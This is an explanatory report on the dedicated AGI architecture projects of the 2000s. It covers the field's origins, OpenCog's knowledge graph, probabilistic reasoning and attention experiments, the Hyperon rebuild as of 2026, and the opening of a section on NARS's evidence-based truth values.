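# Dedicated AGI architecture projects of the 2000s and what became of them

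## The projects and the AI field they started in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks and settings. In the 2000s a few small groups tried to build it directly, while most AI researchers worked on specific problems such as recognising speech or playing chess. Some of these groups designed a whole mind and began programming it. Others started from a mathematical definition of a perfect agent, or from the workings of the human cortex. The main projects were OpenCog, NARS, LIDA, the programs that approximate AIXI, a mathematical ideal, and two Californian companies, Numenta and Vicarious. None of them produced the AI systems that lead the field in December 2026, which are large neural networks that learned most of their abilities from data.

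### The basic terms

Narrow AI is AI for one kind of task. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else. The border between narrow and general is less clear for AlphaZero, a later program that plays chess, shogi and Go. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, still classes it as narrow because it reached that skill through more than five million games against itself and could not carry what it knew from one game to the next. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that a system could be general without being very sophisticated, and that a system as capable as a person need not think like one.

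A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies its memories, its processes and how control passes between them. A simple one might have a short-term memory for the current goal and sensory input, a long-term memory of rules, and a cycle that picks one rule at each step and carries it out. The architecture stays the same from task to task, while the system's knowledge is supposed to change.

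That knowledge can take two different forms. In a symbolic representation, discrete symbols stand for things, and the program manipulates them by rule. Rathi's example is the sentence "The apple is red". One symbol stands for the apple, another for the colour, and a stored link joins them. Anyone can open the file and read or correct the link. A learned representation is an internal encoding that a system acquires from data. A network trained on enough pictures of apples will also respond differently to red and green ones, but the information is spread across a great many numbers, and no line in the network mentions apples.

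Those numbers come from training. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. To teach a network to read handwritten digits, a training program feeds in an image of a 7. The units multiply and add, and the network gives "7" a score of, say, 30 per cent, when the right score is 100 per cent. For every weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a short step in that direction. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η sets the length of the step. After many thousands of images, the network can read digits that were not among them, though the programmer never explained what a 7 looks like.

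### The older architectures

The AGI projects had earlier work to build on. By 2000, two cognitive architectures were well established: Soar, which John Laird leads at the University of Michigan, and ACT-R, which John Anderson leads at Carnegie Mellon University. Both store much of their knowledge as if-then rules. A rule for arithmetic might be "if the goal is to add two numbers and the units column comes to more than nine, then carry a one."

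Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, observe that symbolic systems are good at planning and reasoning but cope less well with perception and changing surroundings. Soar itself has no real perceptual system for physical sensors, so the researchers who built the Rosie agent in Soar had to add one. Purely symbolic architectures were most popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. Designers knew about their weakness, and most architectures that appeared after 2000 were hybrids, which combine symbols with network-like parts. Soar's ninth version also added non-symbolic elements.

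The newer projects also differed somewhat in purpose from the established cognitive architectures. Much of the work on cognitive architectures is psychology, where a good model of a person doing sums should reproduce human mistakes that the builder of a capable machine would want to avoid. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that only a small number of architectures explicitly pursued AGI. These included NARS, LIDA and CogPrime (the design behind OpenCog), but also the established Soar and ACT-R.

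### How AGI became a field of its own

General intelligence was one of AI's first goals in the 1950s, but it proved so hard that most of the field moved to narrower problems with more immediate uses. Goertzel (2007), who led the work that became OpenCog, complained of "distressingly little research" on systems that could reflect on themselves, learn creatively and adapt. He attributed this to the work being harder in practice than narrow AI, and harder mathematically than the theory of totally general intelligence, which can ignore the limits of real computers. The dissenters' basic disagreement with the mainstream was that they did not expect narrow successes to add up to a mind, since a better chess program, for example, would have none of the abilities Goertzel listed.

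Reputation probably mattered too. Goertzel had the impression that many academics were more interested in general and even superhuman AI than they liked to admit to colleagues. He was an organiser promoting the subject, so he was not a neutral witness, but his figures give some idea of how marginal it was. By his account, mainstream AI conferences had no workshops or special sessions on it around 2002, and by early 2007 perhaps 50 out of 2,000 people at such a conference wanted to talk about it.

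The field's name came from a search for a book title. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, because the opposite of strong is weak and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, the quantity that IQ tests are meant to measure. Goertzel spread the term, but he learned some years later that Mark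 Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used it in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks.

In May 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, the president of Goertzel's company Novamente, held a workshop that brought together academic and industrial researchers and futurists. Attendees included Stan Franklin, the creator of LIDA; Sam Adams, who led IBM's Joshua Blue project; Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of making advanced AI safe; and Hugo de Garis, who worked on evolving neural circuits in hardware. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two camps was. A regular conference series began in 2008 at Franklin's university in Memphis, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* started in 2009. There was also a society, so the subject now had the usual institutions of an academic field, somewhat apart from the big AI conferences.

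### What each project thought was missing

The founders agreed that mainstream AI lacked something and disagreed about what it was.

Goertzel thought AI lacked integration. Researchers already had algorithms for reasoning, learning and directing attention, and OpenCog was meant to make many of them work together on one shared store of knowledge, the Atomspace. Pei Wang of Temple University took nearly the opposite view. His system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), applies a single principle of reasoning to everything, on the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or time. Franklin drew on psychology for LIDA, which implements a theory of human cognition in which contents compete for a global workspace. The workspace has limited capacity and broadcasts the winning content to every other process in the mind.

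Marcus Hutter, now at the Australian National University, thought the field needed an exact definition of what it was trying to build. His definition of an ideal agent, AIXI, cannot be run on any computer, so practical work has to approximate it. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld-computer company Palm, believed the cortex held the key to building intelligent machines, and he started Numenta to work out how. Vicarious, which followed in 2010, also drew on the brain. Both companies wanted to build machines that learn, but thought standard neural networks had the wrong structure.

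These diagnoses conflict and imply different ideas of progress. If AI lacks integration, then joining a reasoner to a learner should give more than the two achieve separately. If Wang is right, adding more algorithms wastes effort and may do harm. Someone who accepts Hutter's definition will look for closer approximations to it that need less computation, and will care little whether they resemble a brain. All the projects set out to find the right structure or principle first and then build. None of them proposed to take a fairly simple learning network and improve it mainly by adding computation, data and parameters, the approach now known as scaling.

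The older outlook persisted as late as 2022, when Rathi compared brain emulation, AIXI and integrated cognitive architectures as routes to AGI. Rathi judged integrated cognitive architectures the most promising, because brain emulation needed scanning technology that did not yet exist and approximations of AIXI were too slow.

### How big the field was

Nobody knows how many such designs there have been, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that there are around 300 cognitive architectures. They found 195 of them named in 17 surveys, catalogues and search results. From these, they kept only implemented architectures with several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application, though they relaxed these criteria slightly for the newest. That left 84, of which 49 were still active in 2016.

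The best counts of AGI projects come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Its first survey, by Seth Baum, found 45 active projects in 30 countries in 2017. The second, by Fitzgerald and colleagues, found 72 in 37 countries in 2020, an apparent increase of 60 per cent in three years.

Nearly all of the apparent growth came from a more thorough search. For the second survey, the team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. They then applied the wider search to 2017 and found 70 projects active that year. By 2020, 57 of these were still active, 13 had dropped out, and 15 new ones had appeared, so the field had grown by two projects.

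The 2020 count defined "active" loosely, including any project with a visible update in the previous three years, even a blog post. A group that disbanded in 2019 still counted. OpenCog, NARS, LIDA, AIXI, Numenta's project and Vicarious are all among the 72 projects, which shows that they had some recent activity but is little evidence of whether they were making progress.

The largest project had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. In their survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues called a project small if it had about five full-time people or fewer and large if it had about 50 or more. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that headcount is only a rough guide to what a project can do, since talent, money and computing power also matter and often go unreported.

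Neither review measured the competition from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left it out because in 2016 its users were mostly solving practical problems and had no unified model of intelligence, though they expected it to play some part in later architectures. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that did only deep learning unless, like DeepMind and OpenAI, they said they were trying to build AGI. There was too much deep learning work to survey project by project, and it would have crowded out everything else. Whether deep learning could lead to AGI was disputed at the time, and Fitzgerald and colleagues cite Wang among the researchers who thought it fundamentally limited.

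### The test, and the frontier in December 2026

Although these projects had very different aims, this report measures them all by whether the design, or a direct descendant of it, runs the strongest general AI systems in existence. A direct descendant keeps the original's central mechanism, such as OpenCog's shared graph or LIDA's competition for a global workspace. A system whose builders arrived at a similar idea independently does not count. The standard is severe, and a project can fail it and still produce good psychology, a useful product or ideas that others adopt. But it seems fair, because the founders set out to build general intelligence.

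The strongest systems at the end of 2026 are large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and other data. They often work as agents: the model chooses actions in a loop, while the software around it, called the scaffold, supplies tools and manages the loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can run unattended, and the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5, added to METR's results in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November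 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newsroom America also reports that models do less well on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models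 on the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

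## OpenCog: many algorithms working on one shared graph of knowledge

Goertzel has been trying to build his integrated system since the late 1990s, under four successive names: Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and OpenCog Hyperon. The first three led to virtual pets, data-analysis tools and some small demonstrations of reasoning. Hyperon, the current system, is still in early development in 2026.

### From Webmind to OpenCog

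Webmind consisted of many small programs, called agents, which looked for patterns across the internet. Goertzel had tried similar ideas in the early 1990s without practical results, and he wondered whether they simply needed more scale. According to his account, quoted in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), the computers and networks of the time were not good enough for Webmind, so from 2001 he and his team reorganised the same philosophy into a more structured program, the Novamente Cognition Engine.

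Novamente differed from Webmind mainly in the order of work. Webmind took each agent in turn and let it carry out its various functions, while Novamente took each cognitive process in turn, such as reasoning, and applied it to a store of passive data. Goertzel judged that Novamente's arrangement was better suited to ordinary computers, which keep memory separate from the processor. The team included Cassio Pennachin, André Senna and, for a time, Pei Wang, the creator of NARS. They published papers on individual algorithms and put some of the software to limited practical use, especially in language processing and signal analysis.

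In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open-source code under the name OpenCog. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, a wiki page from 2009, divides the framework into the AtomSpace, which holds knowledge, and the CogServer, a scheduler that runs cognitive algorithms as plug-ins. People could build many things on this platform. CogPrime, which Goertzel later renamed PrimeAGI, is his design for a mind on it, so somebody can use OpenCog to analyse genes without testing CogPrime.

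### Atoms, truth and attention

The Atomspace is a graph of nodes and links, both called atoms. To store the statement that cats are animals, a program creates one node for "cat", another for "animal", and an inheritance link from the first to the second. A link can join more than two atoms and can also point to another link, so the program can store "Ann believes that cats are animals" by adding a belief link from Ann to the existing inheritance link. Goertzel's team first called this structure a generalised hypergraph and later a metagraph.

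Most knowledge is uncertain, so a statement carries a truth value with two numbers. The strength *s* is a probability and the confidence *c* expresses how well the evidence supports that probability. *Probabilistic Logic Networks for Temporal and Procedural Reasoning* gives the mathematics underneath, which is a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible probability is. Two parameters fix its shape:

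α = α₀ + *s*·*c*·*k*/(1 − *c*)

β = β₀ + (1 − *s*)·*c*·*k*/(1 − *c*)

The starting values α₀ and β₀ are usually 0.5, and *k* is a setting called the lookahead. The quantity *c*·*k*/(1 − *c*) works like a number of observations. If *k* is 10, a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to 10 observations and a confidence of 0.9 to 90. With a strength of 0.8, the lower confidence gives α = 8.5 and β = 2.5, and the higher gives α = 72.5 and β = 18.5. Both curves centre near 0.8, but the second is much narrower.

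An atom can also carry two attention values. Short-term importance governs how much processor time the atom gets now, and long-term importance governs whether it stays in memory. Both are independent of truth, so a system can assign high confidence to the statement that Paris is in France and still give it low short-term importance while stacking blocks.

### What each algorithm takes in and returns

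The language tools turn sentences into atoms. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) describes a chain of programs that starts with the link parser, originally from Carnegie Mellon University. The parser identifies and labels the connections between words in an English sentence. A second program, RelEx, turns these into more abstract relations, such as who did what to whom, and works out what pronouns refer to. Further programs were supposed to convert RelEx's output into atoms and, for replies, atoms back into sentences. In April 2013 the newer converters were still incomplete, and the older sentence generator worked only for simple sentences.

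MOSES takes a table of input values and a column of outputs and looks for the simplest program that reproduces the outputs, according to the OpenCog blog entries that Open Hub collects. In a medical table, each row might be a patient, each input column a gene that is active or inactive, and the output column a diagnosis. MOSES might return a short rule that a biologist can read, such as "gene 3 active and gene 8 inactive". It searches by a form of evolution, varying promising candidates and keeping those that score well. It first rewrites candidates into a standard form so that it does not repeat work on programs that look different but do the same thing.

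The proposed vision system was DeSTIN, a hierarchical deep-learning network whose lower levels respond to small patches of an image over short periods and whose higher levels combine the results. It would take in raw sensory data and return patterns that OpenCog could treat as objects and events. Goertzel expected reasonable results from placing DeSTIN between the robot's sensors and OpenCog as a sealed unit. He thought robust intelligence would need direct links between the two systems' internal networks, so that reasoning could influence perception while it was happening, but this was still a plan in 2012.

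The Economic Attention Network (ECAN) updates the importance values of atoms based on their current values and on which atoms have recently been useful. It treats importance as money. Atoms gain it as wages for being useful and lose it as rent, and it spreads along links between atoms that tend to be important at the same time. The atoms with the highest short-term importance make up the attentional focus, a kind of working memory that other algorithms can search first.

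The remaining major component, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), takes statements with truth values and derives new statements, calculating a truth value for each. According to the encyclopedia article *Probabilistic logic network*, Goertzel developed it with Matt Iklé, Izabela Lyon Freire Goertzel and Ari Heljakka, originally for Novamente. PLN was the design's main tool for reasoning about facts, and its arithmetic shows why the design needed an attention system.

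### One deduction, worked through

PLN's basic deduction starts from "A is B" and "B is C" and estimates to what degree A is C. Let A be the students at a music college, B people who play an instrument, and C people who read music. Suppose 80 per cent of the students play an instrument and the rest sing, and 90 per cent of all players read music. Of all the people in the system's knowledge, 20 per cent play an instrument and 30 per cent read music. In PLN's notation, *s*_AB = 0.8, *s*_BC = 0.9, *s*_B = 0.2 and *s*_C = 0.3.

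The students who play are easy to deal with. They are 0.8 of the total, and 0.9 of them should read music, which contributes 0.72. For the students who do not play, PLN needs the chance that a non-player reads music. People who both play and read are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the population, so people who read without playing are 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. Non-players are 0.8 of the population, and 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. The non-playing students are 0.2 of the college, and 0.2 × 0.15 contributes another 0.03. The answer is 0.75. The general formula does the same in one line:

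*s*_AC = *s*_AB·*s*_BC + (1 − *s*_AB)(*s*_C − *s*_B·*s*_BC)/(1 − *s*_B)

The calculation assumes that once we know whether somebody plays, being a student at the college doesn't change the chance that they read music. This is a bad assumption for the singers, who usually learn to read music as part of their studies. If nine in ten of them do, the true figure is 0.90. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) acknowledges that the independence assumption is crude, and describes an alternative formula with a different and arguably less crude assumption. It adds, fairly, that other probabilistic methods make similar or worse assumptions.

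A program can estimate *s*_AB by counting cases in a database, and it can get other links from parsed text, a hand-made ontology or earlier deductions. The term probabilities *s*_B and *s*_C are harder to estimate, because they depend on what the system counts as the whole population. Suppose the population also includes nine times as many objects and places as people, so that *s*_B falls to 0.02 and *s*_C to 0.03. The music-college answer falls only slightly, to 0.72. But for a football crowd in which just 10 per cent play an instrument, the same change lowers the answer from about 0.23 to 0.10, even though the evidence about football crowds and music is the same.

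The number of possible deductions is also a problem. A graph of 10,000 concepts with 20 outgoing links each allows 4 million deductions from chains of two links and about 32 billion from chains of five. Each conclusion can become a new link, so the graph gets denser as the system reasons. If every concept were linked to every other, there would be about a trillion two-link deductions. A program that tries them in no particular order will spend almost all its time on conclusions that nobody needs.

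### The claim of cognitive synergy

Goertzel's answer to this explosion was cognitive synergy. Each kind of memory has its own algorithm: PLN for facts, MOSES for procedures, ECAN for attention, and a simulated world for remembered and imagined episodes. When one algorithm makes little progress, the system is meant to translate the problem into another kind of memory and let a different algorithm work on it.

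One of Goertzel's planned tasks for a game character shows how this might work. The character has watched somebody build steps to reach a high object, and now wants such an object but has no materials for steps. There are far too many possible building procedures for MOSES to search blindly, but PLN could infer that steps help because they raise the climber, and that a ladder or a tall friend would do the same. MOSES would then have far fewer procedures to search, and what it learned would go back into the graph as facts for PLN.

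*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) tries to make the idea exact. It describes each process as a set of transitions between states of the system, gives a formal notion of being stuck, and compares the costs of different routes to a result. Roughly, two processes have synergy when translating the problem, working on it in the other form and translating back costs less than carrying on in the original form:

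cost(translate) + cost(work elsewhere) + cost(translate back) < cost(carry on)

This usefully specifies what someone would have to measure. Translation takes computation, and an approximate translation may lose information needed to solve the problem. The inequality could hold for a pair of algorithms on one task and fail for the same pair on another, and the 2017 definition does not establish how often it holds in practice.

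In *CogPrime*, Goertzel calls synergy between a system's algorithms the "secret sauce" and the main missing ingredient in AI. He compares the algorithms to the organs of a body, which evolution has fitted to one another. In his view, earlier integrated systems failed because their builders combined algorithms from different research communities without adapting them closely enough to one another. He lists 14 claims that a reader should accept to find the design viable. They cover the choice of memory types and of particular algorithms, and one holds that a system of this kind, with suitable goals, could behave more ethically than any human being.

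The argument, which Goertzel described as qualitative, concerns a finished CogPrime with a modest amount of experience in a rich environment. At the time, OpenCog implemented only part of the design. The central claim is therefore hard to test, because if a partial system does badly, its builders can reasonably reply that the missing parts were essential. Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues were more cautious in *Cognitive synergy between procedural and declarative learning*, which presented synergy as a hypothesis that "may serve as a foundation" for advanced AGI.

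### The tests of PLN with ECAN

It is possible to test one pair of components, and the OpenCog group did so with PLN and ECAN. Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, took two standard problems from work on Markov logic networks, a rival method that attaches weights to logical rules. The smaller one, "smokes", asks for people's chances of getting cancer, given some facts about smoking and friendship. The two methods gave these probabilities:

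| Person | PLN | Markov logic |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

PLN put the people in nearly the same order, with a tie between Bob and Frank, but its estimates for Edward and Anna were 0.13 and 0.15 lower. It gave all four estimates a confidence of 1. Neither set of numbers is definitively correct, so the comparison shows that PLN could handle a small standard problem but shows little about its accuracy.

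The larger problem, with about 51,000 entities and 430,000 pieces of evidence, was to sort research papers into categories using their authors and citations. Human raters agree on the category 72 per cent of the time, and simple statistical methods reach 66 per cent, about the same as Markov logic. Harrigan and colleagues give these figures for comparison but don't report PLN's accuracy.

ECAN's guidance did not help PLN much on either problem, so the experiments showed little synergy between the two. Harrigan and colleagues called their results "more educational than successful". They suspected that the problems contained too little irrelevant material for attention to matter, and proposed adding some.

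Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues carried out that proposal in *Controlling Combinatorial Explosion in Inference via Synergy with Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2016). They added random smokers to the smokes problem, each with five random associates. In every cycle PLN made five inferences, choosing its starting points by short-term importance. When it reached a surprising conclusion, the program raised that conclusion's importance, and ECAN spread the increase to related atoms. A conclusion was surprising if its probability differed from the average for such statements, for example if Bob was much more likely to smoke than most people in the system.

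As the noise increased, the average number of cycles PLN needed to find the right conclusions with ECAN, over 100 runs, was erratic but stayed in about the same range. Without ECAN, PLN failed to find them once there was any appreciable noise, though in principle it would have found them after a huge amount of time.

This is evidence for synergy, since it compares the pair with PLN alone, but it comes from an easy case. The group had picked the modification because they expected ECAN to help with it, and they changed ECAN during the work. The attentional focus sometimes grew so large that it filled with noise, so they capped it at 30 atoms. A fairer comparison would have been with PLN plus a simple filter, such as looking first at people connected to Anna or Bob. The 2014 test had used backward chaining, which starts from the question and works back to relevant facts, so it would presumably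 have ignored most of the random strangers. The 2016 test used forward chaining, which starts from the facts and is much more likely to follow irrelevant ones.

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that the 2016 example was a toy and that the wider hypothesis needed more work. Their measure of surprise also had the population problem from the deduction example. Every entity in the toy example was a person, so the average was easy to define. In a graph that also contained chairs and cities, the program would first have to identify people as the right comparison group.

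Nobody tested the full claim, that all the components together do what they cannot do separately, because nobody completed the system. For instance, DeSTIN's integration into the design was still largely a plan when Goertzel made the claim.

### What OpenCog ran

In the best-known early demonstration, in 2007 and 2008, a version of the software called the OpenPetBrain controlled dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behaviours by imitation and reward, answered simple questions and commands in English, and explored their surroundings, using what they remembered to guide later learning. Goertzel acknowledged that they did not come close to the intelligence of real dogs. His description lists behaviours but gives no success rates or comparison with a simpler program, so we cannot tell from it how much the architecture contributed.

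In 2009 and 2010 the group connected OpenCog to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, through separate software for perception and movement. Goertzel called the connection extremely simplistic. By 2012 the group was working on characters that would learn to build steps, shelters and bridges in a world inspired by the game Minecraft. Goertzel noted that it would be fairly easy to program these feats directly, and that they would mean something only if the characters learned them through general mechanisms with little feedback.

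OpenCog's commercial uses mostly involved one or two components. Developers combined RelEx and PLN to generate biological hypotheses from the abstracts of medical papers, and applied MOSES to genetics, financial prediction and marketing data. In the genomics work, MOSES found patterns in gene-expression data, and PLN generalised them using a database of biological categories. The developers presented this as an example of synergy between the two algorithms, but showing that PLN improved the predictions would require a comparison with MOSES alone on held-out data.

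OpenCog's own GitHub page lists further uses by companies and research groups: robots at Hanson Robotics, finance at Aidyia, genomics at MOZI and Rejuve.bio, and a system that predicts risk from doctors' notes. The robot work included code for Hanson's humanoids Eva and Sophia, and Ghost, a rule-based tool for scripting dialogue. These uses show that people found parts of OpenCog useful, but a robot's scripted conversation is weak evidence of how intelligent the underlying architecture is.

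The OpenCog page describes the AtomSpace, the shared graph, as active, stable and supported, but lists PLN, the attention system, RelEx, Ghost, the Eva and Sophia code, and the original MOSES under "fossils". A 2024 version of the page called these projects educational and fun, and reported that their development had halted. The later version, still online in May 2026, adds that they validated some design ideas but "turned out to be unworkable". It lists a partial port of MOSES to the AtomSpace among the immature projects.

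That judgment comes from the branch of the project whose contact is Linas Vepstas, a long-standing OpenCog developer. Goertzel's branch decided to rebuild nearly everything, but it did not give up on PLN.

### What Hyperon changes

By about 2020 OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a standard library for neural networks, but OpenCog was far slower than the networks it was meant to work with. Goertzel and colleagues therefore designed Hyperon largely from scratch, but kept the Atomspace and the theory of synergy. In 2023 they still believed that human-level AGI would need more than a system centred on a large language model.

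The biggest new feature is a programming language, MeTTa. Its programs are part of the Atomspace, and they work by finding patterns in the graph and rewriting it. Suppose the graph contains the expression (parent Ann Bob). A program can search for (parent Ann $x), where $x is a blank to fill, and specify (child $x) as the form of the result. MeTTa matches $x to Bob and returns (child Bob). Stored expressions may contain blanks too, so the graph can hold general rules as well as particular facts.

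In the older system, PLN's deduction formula was a hand-written function in another programming language, and the rule in the Atomspace only referred to it by name, so OpenCog could apply the formula but not examine it. If the formula is written in MeTTa, another MeTTa program can find it, reason about it and change it. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) calls MeTTa Hyperon's lowest-level "language of thought" for this reason. The transparency is limited because some atoms still wrap code in languages such as Python. Being able to rewrite a rule also does not enable the system to tell a better rule from a worse one, which is the difficult part of self-improvement.

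Goertzel knew this plan was risky. He had concluded after the mid-1990s that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because some had realized 30 years later that they had spent their careers on programming languages. He thought this case was different because the team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed. Potapov adds that existing graph databases could not do the matching Hyperon depends on, where both the question and the stored knowledge can contain blanks.

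Hyperon also has a distributed Atomspace, which spreads the graph over several computers, and MORK, a faster engine for a single machine. PRIMUS, the newer cognitive architecture, sits above these and coordinates the algorithms. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a second-hand summary of the project's white paper, lists PLN among PRIMUS's parts, along with systems for steering attention, accepting subgoals, managing motivation and transferring knowledge between tasks. Developers can add neural networks in two ways. Wrapping an existing model so that the Atomspace can query its internal activity is much easier, because the model stays on software that already runs it well. Storing a network's numbers in Hyperon's own data structures and training it there is closer to Goertzel's original idea of tight integration.

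### Hyperon in 2026

Hyperon's code is public, so the project can be judged without relying on its publicity. Version 0.2.10 of the main package dates from February 2026 and was still current in late October on PyPI, the public index of Python software. OpenCog says there that Hyperon is at an "active pre-alpha stage", meaning earlier than a first test version. On the interpreter's *Releases* page, TrueAGI, a company that works on Hyperon, lists this version's additions as a specification of MeTTa, documentation and an updated connection to the distributed Atomspace. These changes improve a programming platform, and Hyperon's forum likewise presents the interpreter as a tool for experiments and prototypes.

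A separate program, PeTTa, has made MeTTa much faster by translating it into Prolog, an established language for logic programming. Its designer, Patrick Hammer, reports that PeTTa is on average at least 500 times faster than the main interpreter. He notes in *MeTTa language transpiler* that the main interpreter lacks most of the usual optimisations, so the figure partly reflects how slow that interpreter was. He and a colleague use PeTTa for mobile robots, with reasoning based on NARS. *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*, the code page for MORK, mentions speed-ups of thousands to millions of times on important tasks, but these are potential rather than measured.

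PLN is working again too. TrueAGI's *Releases* page for PLN announced a working and efficient reasoner in version 0.5, in August 2025. The reasoner keeps the most promising inferences in a queue and stops when it runs out of resources, which is a more direct way to deal with the combinatorial explosion than an artificial economy. The release came with four examples: deciding whether a raven flies given conflicting evidence, a robot choosing an object, a plan involving a toothbrush, and the smokes problem, which the group had first run 11 years earlier. Version 0.6, released in February 2026, moved the reasoner to PeTTa without changing how it reasons.

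A faster engine would let PLN make more deductions per second, but someone would still have to supply good truth values and show that the conclusions were useful on large, messy problems. The public releases contain a new language, several ways of running it and a reasoner with toy examples. They do not yet support the claim in *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel's (2025) paper for that year's AGI conference, that the system is "a practical path" to AGI and superintelligence.

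No frontier system in December 2026 runs on the Atomspace or a direct descendant of it. PeTTa, however, has a built-in connection to OpenAI's language and vision models, so a MeTTa program can use them for tasks it cannot do with its own graph.

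## NARS: reasoning with too little knowledge and too little time

Pei Wang spent three years at the company that built Webmind, ending in 2001 as its director of research, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He had already described his own design, NARS, in his 1995 doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, and he has developed it ever since, mostly at Temple University in Philadelphia. Wang expects its single logic to do the planning, learning, remembering and deciding that other designs give to separate parts.

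### What Wang means by intelligence

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He had explained the idea in an earlier plan for the project. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang (2006) asks what people have that ordinary computers and most animals lack. He concludes that we should judge a system by what it can learn to do rather than by its skill at some hard problem, because almost every computer does something better than people do.

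A system has insufficient knowledge if it can encounter problems for which it has neither an algorithm nor the data to learn one. It has insufficient resources if its memory and processing speed are fixed while new tasks, each with its own deadline, can arrive at any moment.

*A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) derives most of NARS's design from two conditions, too little knowledge and too little time. If new experience can overturn anything, the system can have no axioms, hence the "non-axiomatic" in its name, and truth has to mean agreement with its experience so far. If the system has no algorithm for a new problem, it must assemble a solution from small, general steps as it works. Wang thinks a logic is the natural source of such steps, since each rule needs little knowledge and time and applies in any domain. The system must also rank possible paths because it lacks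 the time to try them all, and forget because its memory is finite.

The definition rules out axioms and exhaustive search, but it gives less support for choosing a logic, since someone could accept the definition in full and build a neural network that keeps learning while it works.

### Truth as a count of evidence

The simplest sentence in Narsese, the system's formal language, has the form *S* → *P*, which means that *S* is a special case of *P*, as in "robin → bird". If this statement held perfectly, every robin would be a bird, and every property of birds would be a property of robins. A robin that is a bird, or a property of birds that robins share, is therefore evidence for the statement. A robin that is not a bird, or a property of birds that robins lack, is evidence against it.

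Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, writes *w*⁺ for the amount of positive evidence and *w* for the total. Each statement carries two numbers, a frequency *f* and a confidence *c*:

*f* = *w*⁺/*w*

*c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*)

The constant *k* is usually 1. Suppose a system has met four swans, and three were white. For "swans are white", *f* is 3/4 = 0.75 and *c* is 4/5 = 0.80. The confidence measures how stable the frequency will be when the system meets another swan. The frequency will then be 4/5 = 0.80 if that swan is white and 3/5 = 0.60 if it isn't. The difference between these two values is 0.20, which is 1 − *c*.

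Now another observer reports a single white swan, which gives (1.0, 0.50). The revision rule combines the two statements by adding up their evidence. Four white swans out of five give a frequency of 0.80 and a confidence of 5/6, or 0.83. NARS does not need to store the original counts because it can recover them from the confidence using *w* = *kc*/(1 − *c*), the same conversion that Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) use in OpenCog.

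The confidence also determines how fast a belief changes. A frequency of 0.5 might come from one white swan in two or from 500 in 1,000. Another white swan raises the frequency to 0.67 in the first case and to 0.5005 in the second. This removes the need to set a learning rate, but someone still has to choose *k*, which Wang calls a "personality parameter". With *k* at 10, the four swans would give a confidence of 0.29.

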